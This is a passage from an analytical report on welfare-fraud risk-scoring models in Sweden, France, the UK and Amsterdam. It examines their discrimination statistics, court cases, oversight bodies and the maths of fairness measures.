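According to Riksrevisionen, agency staff review profiles before use and remove or adjust indicators that could lead to discrimination, though they sometimes find this hard because there is little case law. The auditors also report that the agency is still developing a method for finding indirect discrimination in profiles already in use, because it is difficult to judge beforehand. This seems to conflict with the agency's earlier statement that it already used an equal treatment procedure. The agency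 may have abandoned that procedure or decided that it was not good enough.

In 2026, ISF published another report on the subject, covering automation and AI in social insurance. It dealt mainly with how far the agencies could automate their work and made no recommendations to the Social Insurance Agency. The agency replied that it had no comments and welcomed ISF's interest (Försäkringskassan, 2026).

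The National Audit Office examined seven agencies and found that they rarely looked for ethnic discrimination unless someone complained. Several were unsure what personal data they could lawfully use for such checks. In August 2026 the government agreed that this created a clear risk of missing discrimination, and it asked DO to help agencies investigate, including where they use AI. DO has until 1 March 2028 to report on the results, according to the government's reply to the audit, *Riksrevisionens rapport om statens arbete för att motverka risker för etnisk diskriminering* (Regeringen, 2026).

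## France: a bias study made after the lawsuit

CNAF, the national fund that heads France's Caf network, ran the scoring model and compared how it treated different groups. It presented the comparison in October 2025, a year after 15 organisations had gone to court to stop the scoring. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, by contrast, would not release the results of its fairness tests. CNAF's figures imply that the model prompted checks on single parents about five times as often as on other households. By then, CNAF had built a replacement that did not use nationality, sex or address, but it ranked much the same groups highest.

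### Scores for 13 million households

The French data protection authority, CNIL, authorised the scoring in March 2010. CNAF used versions dated 2010, 2014 and 2018 before introducing the current one in January 2026. Each month the model processes data on more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million scores, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital rights group and the first of the claimants.

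CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), a press kit, puts the model's share of all checks at under 1%. This is accurate but understates the model's importance, because 92% of the 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic corrections based on other agencies' records. The model led the Caf to make 166,000 checks that year, including 46% of all on-site checks, the most intrusive kind.

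### What raised a score

In 2022 La Quadrature du Net asked CNAF for the model's full list of inputs, the cut-offs that divided them into categories and the weight of each (La Quadrature du Net, 2022). CNAF refused to release the version in use. CADA, the commission that reviews such refusals, sided with CNAF in December 2022 on the grounds that the model could uncover fraud. CNAF then released parts of the code for the 2010 and 2014 versions.

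CNAF uses logistic regression, which gives each fact about a household a weight called an odds ratio. The odds are the chance that a file contains a large overpayment divided by the chance that it does not. A household with a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 1.7 makes the odds 1.7 to 9, a risk of about 16%. Ratios below 1 lower the risk, and the model multiplies the ratios for different facts together.

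*Mémoire en réplique*, a December 2025 brief by the claimants' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, cites some of the 2014 weights. Being recently widowed, divorced or separated had an odds ratio of 1.85, and having a child over 19 had one of 1.55, so someone in both situations had about 2.9 times the odds of an otherwise identical person in neither. The old code also counted how often people logged in to the website and sent emails.

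CNAF's *Modèle DMDE 2018* is a table of weights for the version of the risk score that the Caf used from late 2019 until the end of 2025. The claimants still did not have the table at the end of January 2026. Single parents had an odds ratio of 1.7 compared with couples with children. The ratio was 1.6 for citizens of countries outside the EU and 1.8 for people who had received minimum income support for at least 13 of the previous 18 months. All else being equal, a single parent with all three characteristics had about 4.9 times the odds of a French couple with children and no such support. If the couple's risk was 5%, the single parent's was about 20%.

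Sex was also an input. The odds ratio was 1.2 for single women without children and 1.1 for single men, although large overpayments were less common among the women (10.5% against 12.0%). This is not necessarily a mistake, because an odds ratio holds the other inputs constant, but the gain in accuracy is small given that it requires using a protected characteristic.

In the 2018 weights, receiving the main adult disability benefit mostly lowered a person's score, although La Quadrature du Net lists disability benefits among the factors that raise it. The largest group of recipients had a ratio of 0.5, which halved their odds, and fewer than one recipient in ten had a ratio above 1. The claim fits better with the allowance for disabled children, because its recipients appeared more often than average among the highest scores.

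### The case before the Conseil d'État

On 15 October 2024 the 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn CNAF's refusal to stop the scoring (case no. 498440). Ten more organisations, including trade unions, later joined in support. The original 15 mainly claim that the scoring uses personal data disproportionately, breaks the rules on automated decisions and discriminates indirectly. As a fallback, they claim that it discriminates directly against single mothers.

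The proportionality claim depends partly on what the model is for. French law gives the fight against benefit fraud constitutional weight, and the claimants argue that finding overpayments does not have the same status. According to their brief, CNAF tells the court that the model is used to fight fraud. In public, CNAF stresses that nearly all its checks look for errors. The model's target supports the public account, since a household can owe €600 without having deceived anyone.

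Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision. The claimants say the same of CNAF's score. CNAF replies that inspectors decide whom to check, and that in the following twelve months they did not check 37% of households with scores between 0.9 and 1. The claimants point out that, in the table that gives this figure, the share of households checked rises with the score, from 28% for scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to 63% in the top band.

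The 37% is good evidence that a high score did not automatically trigger a check, but the score could still decide most cases. According to CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), inspectors see the files in order of score and check nearly all of the top 1%. A 2016 study that CNAF commissioned from Vincent Dubois and two colleagues found that inspectors tended to presume fraud when the model had selected a file, which weakens the protection that human judgement is supposed to give.

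CNAF also argues that a check has no significant effect, because it "simply" requires people to answer an inspector's requests. The rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, disagreed in an October 2025 opinion to the court, calling checks intrusive and potentially stigmatising. The claimants add that if the score made little difference to who was checked, CNAF could not claim the score was necessary.

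The two sides disagree about who bears the burden of proof on discrimination. Under French law, once complainants present facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must justify its conduct. CNAF argues that organisations representing no identified victim cannot rely on this rule, but the claimants cite EU rulings that allowed such organisations to do so. The working group of CNAF's own ethics committee sided with the claimants on this point, recording in its minutes that CNAF had to show that its models did not discriminate.

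The ombudsman concluded that CNAF had not shown that there was no indirect discrimination. La Quadrature du Net describes this as confirmation of "serious discrimination", which goes further than the opinion. The claimants' brief also states that the ombudsman found no legitimate aim, but the passage it quotes refers to the "legitimate objectives" of managing public money well and fighting fraud. In that passage, the ombudsman objected that CNAF had not shown that checking some groups more was a necessary and appropriate way to achieve these objectives.

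The claim of direct discrimination concerns the inputs. About 93% of single-parent households receiving benefits from the Caf are headed by women, so the claimants argue that scoring single parents higher amounts to scoring women higher. CNAF answers that it needs information about households to calculate benefits. That need justifies holding the information, but not necessarily using it to choose whom to check. The Dutch data protection authority made a similar distinction when it accepted nationality as a condition for childcare benefit but not as a risk indicator.

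The claimants asked the Conseil d'État to order CNAF to produce the code in use, and to treat their allegations as established if it refused. Dutch judges had held comparable secrecy against the state in the SyRI case. The claimants also asked the court to refer questions to the EU Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across the EU. The written phase was due to close at the end of January 2026, and La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing that spring. The Conseil d'État appears not to have ruled or referred any questions by early December 2026.

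A ruling against the model would not end targeted checks. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) began a separate case over data sharing between the Caf and the police. The group says the police prompt several thousand benefit checks a year without having to justify their suspicions.

### What CNAF's study measured

The October 2025 study, *Les personas*, compares the makeup of three populations: all recipient households in 2024, the 5% with the highest scores, and the households that the Caf checked that year because of their scores. The table gives the claimants' figures from the study for the 2018 model. The last column, calculated from these rounded shares, compares each group's chance of being checked with that of all other households.

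| Group | All households | Top 5% of scores | Checks | Relative chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On minimum income support | 13% | 49% | 51% | 7 |
| Single parents | 16% | 43% | 49% | 5 |
| One adult, foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% | 3.4 |
| On housing benefit | 41% | 63% | 65% | 2.7 |
| On in-work benefit | 33% | 56% | 56% | 2.6 |
| Main claimant unemployed | 10% | 20% | 22% | 2.5 |
| Allowance for a disabled child | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 2.0 |
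| Two adults, both French | 29% | 16% | 17% | 0.5 |

In France, single parents made up 49% of the checks and 49% of the top 1% of scores, so the ranking alone could explain almost the whole imbalance. Officials' choices seem not to have added much to it, whereas at DUO they had widened the gap between groups far beyond what the score produced.

CNAF explains the disparity by saying that some groups really do have more overpayments. Its random checks support this for single parents, 31% of whom had a large overpayment of the kind the model looks for, compared with 18% of all households. This implies a rate of about 15.5% for everyone else. Single parents were therefore twice as likely as other households to have such an overpayment, but five times as likely to be checked.

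As in Sweden, even an accurate model could produce such a gap, because the Caf use it to check only about one household in 80. But single parents with no large overpayment were almost certainly checked more often too. For them to be checked no more often than other households without one, checks on single parents would have to find no large overpayment only about a sixth as often as checks on everyone else. The Caf record what each check finds, but the claimants report no results by group, which would allow a direct test.

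La Quadrature du Net says that CNAF "recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects" in the study. CNAF calls over-representation a statistical finding, not a value judgement, in the minutes of the meeting that discussed the study, *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025). It says the inputs reflect the rules of each benefit, some of which lead to more errors than others. The claimants reply that the state itself made the rules complicated, and that this cannot justify checking poor people more.

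CNAF's argument was weaker in January 2026, when it told the court that its study was not reliable or significant. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh replied in a brief filed ten days later, *Mémoire en observations*, that CNAF's own statisticians had produced the study and that it covered every recipient, so sampling error could not explain the gaps. The reply is right about unequal selection, but the study does not establish whether the inequality is justified.

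CNAF also told its committee that people furthest from work often live on minimum income support alone, which carries little risk of overpayment. Its own table for the 2018 model contradicts this. Among households whose quarterly income had been zero, 22.2% had a large overpayment, about twice the average in that sample and close to the 23.5% among households whose income varied a lot. The data date from 2016 and 2017, so the pattern may have changed, but CNAF needed newer figures to support its claim.

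### The model in use since January 2026

The new model drops nationality, sex and address, as well as past checks and disputes and nearly all data on how people contact the agency. Removing disputes is a real change, because a recent dispute had the highest ratio in the 2018 model, 3.3.

CNAF now calculates two scores. In March 2025, the state began filling in income declarations for recipients in most of the country. Model 1, which has 17 inputs, covers the months before this change, and model 2, which has 11, covers the months after it. CNAF weights the two scores by the number of months each model covers in the past two years, so model 1 will stop counting in March 2027.

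CNAF no longer uses single parenthood as an input in either model. Model 1 puts 98% of single parents in a broad category of "other situations" with a neutral ratio of 1. Yet single parents make up 43% of its top 5% of scores, the same share as under the 2018 model, which gave them a ratio of 1.7. Other inputs must now be raising single parents' scores.

Child maintenance is one likely reason that so many single parents get high scores. Model 1 gives a ratio of 1.9 to households that could declare maintenance payments, whether or not they declared any, and this identifies many separated parents. Model 2 does not use maintenance, and the share of single parents in its top 5% is slightly lower, at 40%. The two models also differ in other ways, so the maintenance input may not explain the difference. Large benefit payments also raise the score. In model 2, average payments above €1,400 a month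 have a ratio of 2.9.

The new model no longer uses nationality, but according to the claimants in the lawsuit, households in which the main claimant or partner comes from outside the EU are still over-represented among the highest scores. CNAF confirmed to its committee that the old and new models differed little for most of the groups in the study, and attributed this to benefit rules that had not fundamentally changed.

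Model 2 also uses corrections to the pre-filled declarations. If a household lowers the pre-filled income by at least €150 in two or more quarterly declarations, the model multiplies its risk by 2.9. CNAF says such corrections are rare and usually wrong, but it accepts that the pre-filled data sometimes contain errors, usually because information arrives late. A person who corrects the state's mistake can therefore become more likely to face a check.

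On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the new model's code and weights. The claimants say that five days later CNAF was still defending the code's secrecy in court, without mentioning the publication. Outsiders can now calculate the score of any household they can describe, but not how scores are distributed among real recipients. Publication also weakens the argument that people would evade checks if they knew the weights.

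### An ethics committee that could only advise

The ethics committee includes outside experts, user associations, and members of CNAF's board and staff. At its first meeting, CNAF's director general, Nicolas Grivel, said the committee would discuss issues and could make recommendations, but would not take decisions, according to CNAF's *Séance d'installation du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025). He also said that CNAF had to keep using algorithms to target its checks, so the choice between targeting and random selection was largely settled before the committee began its work.

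The committee first discussed the new model on 17 June 2025. By then, CNAF had already chosen 17 inputs and had been testing the model since April. According to CNAF's minutes, members rightly asked for a detailed explanation of why some groups were over-represented, and for a guarantee that correlations between the inputs and protected characteristics would not lead to indirect discrimination.

In October members pressed CNAF about indirect discrimination against single-parent families. CNAF answered that the inputs did not target social groups as such, which addresses only direct discrimination. One participant suggested comparing targeted checks with a campaign to prevent overpayments. Another pointed out that no algorithm can meet every definition of fairness at once, so CNAF had to choose one, but the minutes do not record a choice.

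The working group met a month later to look more closely at single parents. It concluded that the same analysis should be done for nationality and disability, though the model's launch was less than two months away. The group also considered whether a different target, such as overpayments of at least €1,000, would change who was selected. According to the minutes, it ruled out testing this because building another model would take disproportionate work. CNAF kept the €600 threshold, which inflation had made easier to reach than in 2018.

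Committee members obtained fuller documents and a promise to study how inspectors used the model after its launch, but the minutes of these four meetings record no change to the model's inputs or target at their request. The committee may have had more influence through the court. Some of the claimants sit on the committee, and CNAF had sent members its study without marking it confidential, so the claimants could submit it to the judges.

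The working group expected the Caf to use scores to select many more households for checks, as pre-filled declarations made other checks unnecessary. It noted that these checks would then be less concentrated on single parents. Single parents would make up about half of the households checked if the Caf checked the top 1% of scores, and 40% to 43% if it checked the top 5%. But the top 5% is 690,000 households, so the number of single-parent households checked would rise from about 69,000 to at least 276,000.

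## United Kingdom: a published fairness assessment and the conclusions drawn from it

Britain's benefits department, DWP, published its own comparison of groups on a government website in July 2025, whereas CNAF's reached the French judges through the organisations suing CNAF. DWP's comparison showed that a model for screening requests for advance payments had referred non-UK nationals for a check 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept using the model, though it promised to retrain it.

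### Screening requests for an advance

People who claim Universal Credit can ask for a repayable advance to cover their bills until their first regular payment arrives. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion. It used to check claimants' circumstances at a face-to-face appointment before paying, but then it opened online applications. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the National Audit Office found around 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in the first 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million.

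DWP responded with several new controls, including a machine learning model that it has used since 2021-22. It trained the model on past claimants' data and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. As soon as a request arrives, the model estimates the probability that it is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who looks at the evidence and approves or refuses the advance. DWP mixes in some randomly chosen low-risk requests and does not tell the employee how the model rated each request.

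### From a redacted release to a published one

DWP released an earlier fairness analysis in 2024 with parts blacked out. The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, pressed for more. After one of its recommendations, DWP privately briefed some members on the earlier results. It then wrote the 2025 assessment in a form it was willing to publish. DWP's most senior official, Sir Peter Schofield, told MPs in December 2025 that the earlier version might have given too much away, according to the transcript in the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025).

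Outsiders still know little about how the model works. DWP withheld 17 items from *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its December 2025 entry in the government's register of algorithms, on the grounds that disclosure could hamper the fight against crime. The withheld items include the training data, how often DWP uses the model, and the model's name and version number. A version number seems unlikely to help a fraudster. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a charity, told Trendall that people can challenge a refused freedom of information request but have no similar way to challenge omissions from the register.

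### What the assessment found

DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025. The analysts kept one randomly chosen request per claimant so that repeat applicants would not distort the results. They counted a referral as correct if the employee refused to pay. They then divided each group's referral rate and precision by those of a comparison group.

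| Group | Compared with | Referral rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
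| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP calls a difference "notable" if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25. These limits are much stricter than Sweden's, under which a model could pass while selecting women at almost three times the rate of men. But a notable difference only helps officials decide whether to act, and does not oblige DWP to do so.

The ratio of 49.24 for people aged 66 and over comes from only 0.1% of the requests. This group is also unusual because it includes only people who qualify through a partner or are moving from tax credits, an older benefit. The results for people aged 55 to 65 are harder to dismiss. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and its referrals were correct only 0.58 times as often. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for the older groups.

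Neil Couling, DWP's director general for services and fraud, told the committee that the model flags pensioners because they cannot normally claim Universal Credit. When Sarah Olney MP pointed out that the problem began at age 45, he replied that pensioners can have much younger partners. That may explain some of the referrals, but the model referred couples less often than single claimants overall. Separate age results for couples and single claimants would have tested his explanation, but DWP did not publish them.

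### When the two ratios agree

DWP regards an outcome as "good" when a group's two ratios are consistent, which in practice means both are above 1 or both are below 1. It takes this as a sign that the model refers the group's requests in line with how common fraud is among them. But precision covers only the requests the model referred, so it cannot show how common fraud is among all the group's requests.

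Couples passed this test with ratios of 0.83 and 0.24. The model referred them almost as often as single claimants, although its referrals of couples were correct only about a quarter as often. Couples may even have faced more wrongful referrals than single claimants. The share of a group that the model wrongly refers is

false positive share = referral rate × (1 − precision)

If precision for single claimants is p, the false positive share for couples is 0.83 × (1 − 0.24p) / (1 − p) times that of single claimants. Couples therefore have the higher share if p is above about 21%. DWP publishes only the ratios, not precision, so readers cannot tell whether p is that high.

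The youngest group also passed, with ratios of 1.67 and 1.21. By the same formula, the model wrongly referred a larger share of people aged 16 to 24 than of people aged 35 to 44, unless more than about 66% of its referrals in the older group were correct.

Precision was almost the same for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, so the gap in wrongful referrals must be at least as large as the gap in referrals. If the model refers 200 of 10,000 requests from UK nationals and a quarter of those referrals are correct, staff refuse 50 and clear 150. With the published ratios, the model refers 454 of 10,000 requests from non-UK nationals, and staff refuse 110 and clear 344, which is 2.3 times as many wrongful referrals. Different starting figures would change the counts, but the ratio could not fall below 2.27. Among honest applicants alone, the gap would be at least as wide unless fraud were less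 common among non-UK nationals.

This does not prove that the model is unfair to non-UK nationals. Adjusted for group size, staff refused about 2.2 times as many flagged requests from non-UK nationals as from UK nationals, so fraudulent requests may be about twice as common among non-UK nationals. But the model may also flag requests from non-UK nationals more readily and miss similar fraud among UK nationals. DWP could investigate this by comparing refusal rates for the random low-risk requests that its staff already check, but it published no such comparison. A higher refusal rate for UK nationals would suggest that the model was missing more fraud in that group.

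A refusal is also not proof of fraud. Non-UK nationals might find it harder to produce documents at short notice, and staff might refuse to pay them for that reason. The model's precision for this group would then look better than it was.

DWP describes this result inconsistently. It first reports that referrals of non-UK nationals were as likely to be correct as those of UK nationals, then cites a "reduced likelihood" of correct referrals among its reasons for retraining. Only the first statement is accurate, because the difference between 0.97 and 1 was not statistically significant. The number of wrongful referrals was a better reason for retraining.

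### A short delay and a small saving

DWP's main defence is that a wrongful referral does the claimant little harm. When staff approved a request that the model had flagged, the median delay was one day, while requests that no fraud control had flagged were typically paid the same day. A refusal does not stop someone from applying again or end their Universal Credit claim, and a person always makes the decision.

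A median wait of a day is far less of a burden than Pepita Ceelie's investigation in Rotterdam, which lasted more than five months. But the median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and DWP does not break down the delays by nationality or age. It also excludes honest people whom staff wrongly refused. Being flagged for possible fraud has sometimes had worse consequences. DWP used to put Universal Credit claims on hold while officials investigated, but stopped doing so routinely after feedback from claimants and elected representatives, according to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*.

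The savings are also small. In a letter after the hearing, Schofield (2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*) put them at less than £5 million over three years. They came from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected, which works out to at most about £710 a request. The cost of building and running the model is unknown. When Trendall's sister publication asked whether the savings had exceeded that cost, DWP did not say.

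The fairness assessment had justified the model partly by the scale of advances fraud, which it said the model had helped to cut by more than half. Schofield credits DWP's wider controls with preventing much more fraud than the model caught directly. The size of the fall is very uncertain. The audit office's figures imply advances fraud of £65 million to £98 million a year, and DWP's estimate for 2024-25 ranges from zero to £60 million. DWP infers that estimate from its wider fraud statistics because it has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent.

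Selman questions whether the model is proportionate given such small savings. Proportionality is part of the legal test for indirect discrimination. Even if the model is three times as good as random selection, as DWP says, saving less than £1.7 million a year is a weak justification for more than doubling non-UK nationals' chance of a check. DWP's best reply is that the checks are quick, so the missing figures on the slowest cases matter.

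### Eight characteristics left out

The Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, including age, sex, race, disability and religion. DWP tested only age, which it can work out from a claimant's date of birth. For other characteristics, it relies on optional questions in the application and uses the answers only if at least 70% of people respond. Too few of the people the model flagged had answered. The assessment therefore cannot show whether the model referred women more often than men, which was the clearest problem in Sweden.

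The 70% rule makes sense because a comparison of those who answered could be misleading if fraudsters mostly skip the questions. But DWP does not say whether the response rate fell just short of 70% or far below it. It also could not examine combinations of protected characteristics.

DWP adds that nationality is not a protected characteristic. This is misleading, because section 9 of the Act defines race to include nationality. The ratio of 2.27 is therefore evidence about a protected characteristic, though a crude measure, since it groups together people from every other country.

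Trendall reports that Amnesty International told the committee DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". "Untested" would be more accurate. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, also had no data on students' origins until Statistics Netherlands linked the records. DWP could explore a similar link with census records, which include ethnicity, or survey a sample of the people the model flagged.

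Amnesty also objected that DWP was using the lack of data to excuse itself from its legal duty to ensure equal treatment. DWP does not say this outright and maintains that it has met its equality duties. But by its own count it had tested one of nine protected characteristics, and had found notable differences for that one. This was not enough evidence to conclude that concerns about discrimination in general were minimal.

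### A confidential assurance about nationality

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) checks whether British public bodies respect the rights that EU citizens kept after Brexit. It looked into reports that the model might discriminate against some nationalities and decided on 6 August 2026 to take no further action. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP shared classified information with IMA staff, including during a visit, which satisfied them that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model".

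That may well be true of the model's inputs, but the ratio of 2.27 measures whom the model selects. DUO's profile did not use origin either, and the disparity there was found only when someone compared the groups.

Couling's evidence to MPs suggests how a disparity could arise at DWP without nationality as an input. He said that people from abroad try to get advances they are not entitled to, and that the model, in helping to prevent this, also picks up people from abroad who live in Britain and are entitled to claim. If he is right, some input must be acting as a proxy for coming from abroad.

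The IMA also concluded that EU citizens with rights under the Brexit agreements faced no increased risk of disadvantage from the model. The published ratio does not directly contradict this, because it covers all non-UK nationals and EU citizens may fare better than the rest. But the IMA gives no referral rate for EU citizens, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

It also cites assurances from other organisations, but some of these offer little support. DWP itself wrote the entry in the register of algorithms, and the entry repeats the conclusion of DWP's fairness assessment. The National Audit Office has examined DWP's use of machine learning, but one of its reports noted growing concern about fairness and transparency, according to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*.

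### From fairness to effectiveness

At the December 2025 hearing, Couling said he had renamed the fairness assessment an "effectiveness" assessment because many commentators had misunderstood it. He argued that fraudsters hide among people with protected characteristics, for example by claiming to be disabled to get more money, so a model that finds them will appear to target disabled people. He said DWP should ask whether the model is better at finding fraudsters than at catching legitimate claimants.

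His example does not fit DWP's results, because the model referred people who reported an illness only 0.37 times as often as others. His general point is sound, since unequal referral rates alone do not prove that a model is unfair. But DWP would have to answer his question separately for each group, and the assessment does not include the false positive rates by group needed to do that.

The change of name could also affect what DWP tries to fix. Couling told MPs that false referrals waste money, so DWP has its own reason to refer fewer people over 55. It has no such reason to refer fewer non-UK nationals, because referring them is about as productive as referring anyone else. DWP could therefore retrain the model to find fraud more efficiently and leave the ratio of 2.27 unchanged.

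Couling said at the hearing that retraining was "ongoing". On 3 September 2026, the committee published DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, about the model's effectiveness assessment. DWP appears not to have published another full fairness assessment since July 2025. The IMA, which closed its case between 10 July and 3 September 2026, mentions only the 2025 assessment. The National Audit Office's July 2026 report on DWP's accounts does not discuss the model. To show that retraining had reduced the disparities, DWP would need to publish the same ratios for requests that the new version has scored.

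### A live test on wider case reviews

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 DWP was testing an AI model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. DWP says staff will make all decisions, while researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants. Amnesty International has called for an independent review of all DWP's digital systems.

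These checks, called Targeted Case Reviews, affect far more people than the advances model does. Schofield told the committee that about 6,000 agents worked on them and had reviewed 900,000 cases in the previous year. Couling put the current hit rate at about 28%. At that rate, around 650,000 of 900,000 reviews would find nothing to correct, so even a modest difference between groups could mean many thousands of unnecessary reviews. One claimant told the committee in confidence about going through three reviews. DWP could not defend these reviews by citing the one-day delay, because it measured that delay only for advances.

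The potential savings are also much larger. According to the National Audit Office, Universal Credit overpayments were £6.7 billion in 2025-26, more than a hundred times the upper end of DWP's range for advances fraud in 2024-25. A model that steered reviews towards incorrect claims could spare many people an unnecessary check. Researchers at York Law School have studied claimants' experiences of the reviews, and Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* includes their September 2026 report on making the process fairer.

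DWP has also developed models for particular kinds of error, including one for claimants who live with an undeclared partner. Couling told MPs that no data can prove that two people are living together as a couple, and that claimants sometimes think DWP's decision is completely wrong. The MP Anna Dixon said that the rules seemed to punish single mothers. If DWP trains a model on past decisions about who lives with a partner, the model will learn whom officials tended to suspect, including any bias against single mothers. An assessment that counts a referral as correct whenever an official agrees with it would not detect that bias.

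## Amsterdam: a model built to be fair that failed its live trial

Amsterdam compared groups before its model, Smart Check, affected any applicants, whereas Britain's DWP had used its advances model for more than three years before it published such a comparison. Amsterdam also decided in advance which measure of fairness the model should meet, and it abandoned the project when a live trial in 2023 went badly.

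### A design meant to avoid earlier mistakes

A caseworker reviews every welfare application in Amsterdam and can pass suspicious ones to the city's investigators. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted the model to flag fewer people than caseworkers did and to be right about more of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection. The main aim, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), was to spare people debts, because anyone who receives too much welfare must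 repay the excess.

The developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so an official can see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised or lowered the score. Rotterdam's model, which used 500 decision trees, was much harder to follow. Smart Check's 15 inputs included earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnic origin.

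The training data were a weaker part of the design. The model learned from about 3,400 investigations, which caseworkers had chosen. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that the labels depended on subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, whose Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam was among the groups the city consulted, warns that a model trained on such records will repeat their biases.

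The city also planned several human checks, described in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, a national list of government algorithms. One employee would decide whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, a second would investigate it and a third would decide on the benefit. The city trained staff not to rely too heavily on the model.

### Approval from experts, objections from welfare recipients

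The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council opposed it. The council is a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. Officials presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with its members twice more, but in March 2022 the council told the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of risk. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

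The council also objected that too few applications were fraudulent, around 3% by its estimate, to justify scoring everyone. The city's own figures are similar. If caseworkers flagged about 7% of people and more than half of the investigations found nothing, investigators found a problem with at most 3.5%. This excludes problems the caseworkers missed, but it supports the council's view that the model would process many people's data to find few problems.

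In response, the city removed age and several other inputs and continued the project. The Participation Council therefore had more influence on the model's design than CNAF's ethics committee had in France, but no more say over whether to use it. Amsterdam's elected councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot.

### Results of the first model

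The city chose to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of a whole group that the model wrongly flags. It wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly, and it argued that the false discovery rate was mainly a measure of efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to measure than the false positive rate, because officials need to check only the applications that the model flags. The false positive rate also depends on how many of the unflagged applications were correct.

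In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

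The city then applied the same test to its caseworkers, which was unusual. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. Without this comparison, the city could have assumed that keeping the old process was neutral.

The city ran the journalists' tests on its own records and returned totals, from which Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first model.

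| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Referral rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |

Three of the four measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants. The exception was the false discovery rate, which means the model was wrong more often when it flagged a Dutch person. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. The city's 30% figure matches the false positive share, but among applicants who did not deserve an investigation, the model flagged non-Dutch people 70% more often than Dutch people.

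### Why the measures conflict

Simple arithmetic connects these measures. Let *b* be a group's base rate, here the share of applicants who deserve an investigation. The model's *true positive rate* is the share of those applicants that it flags. The share of the whole group that it flags correctly is therefore *b* × true positive rate.

Precision gives the number of wrong referrals for each correct one. If precision is 75%, there is one wrong referral for every three correct ones, or (1 − 0.75)/0.75. Multiplying the correct referrals by this ratio gives the wrong referrals as a share of the whole group, which is the false positive share. Only a share 1 − *b* of the group did not deserve an investigation, so dividing by 1 − *b* gives the false positive rate:

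false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

The table contains enough information to check this. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group that did not deserve an investigation, which was 40.3% for non-Dutch applicants and 53.0% for Dutch applicants. The base rates were therefore about 59.7% and 47.0%. Subtracting the false positive share from the referral rate gives the correct referrals, and dividing these by the base rates gives true positive rates of 59.2% and 44.4%. The formula then reproduces the published false positive rates:

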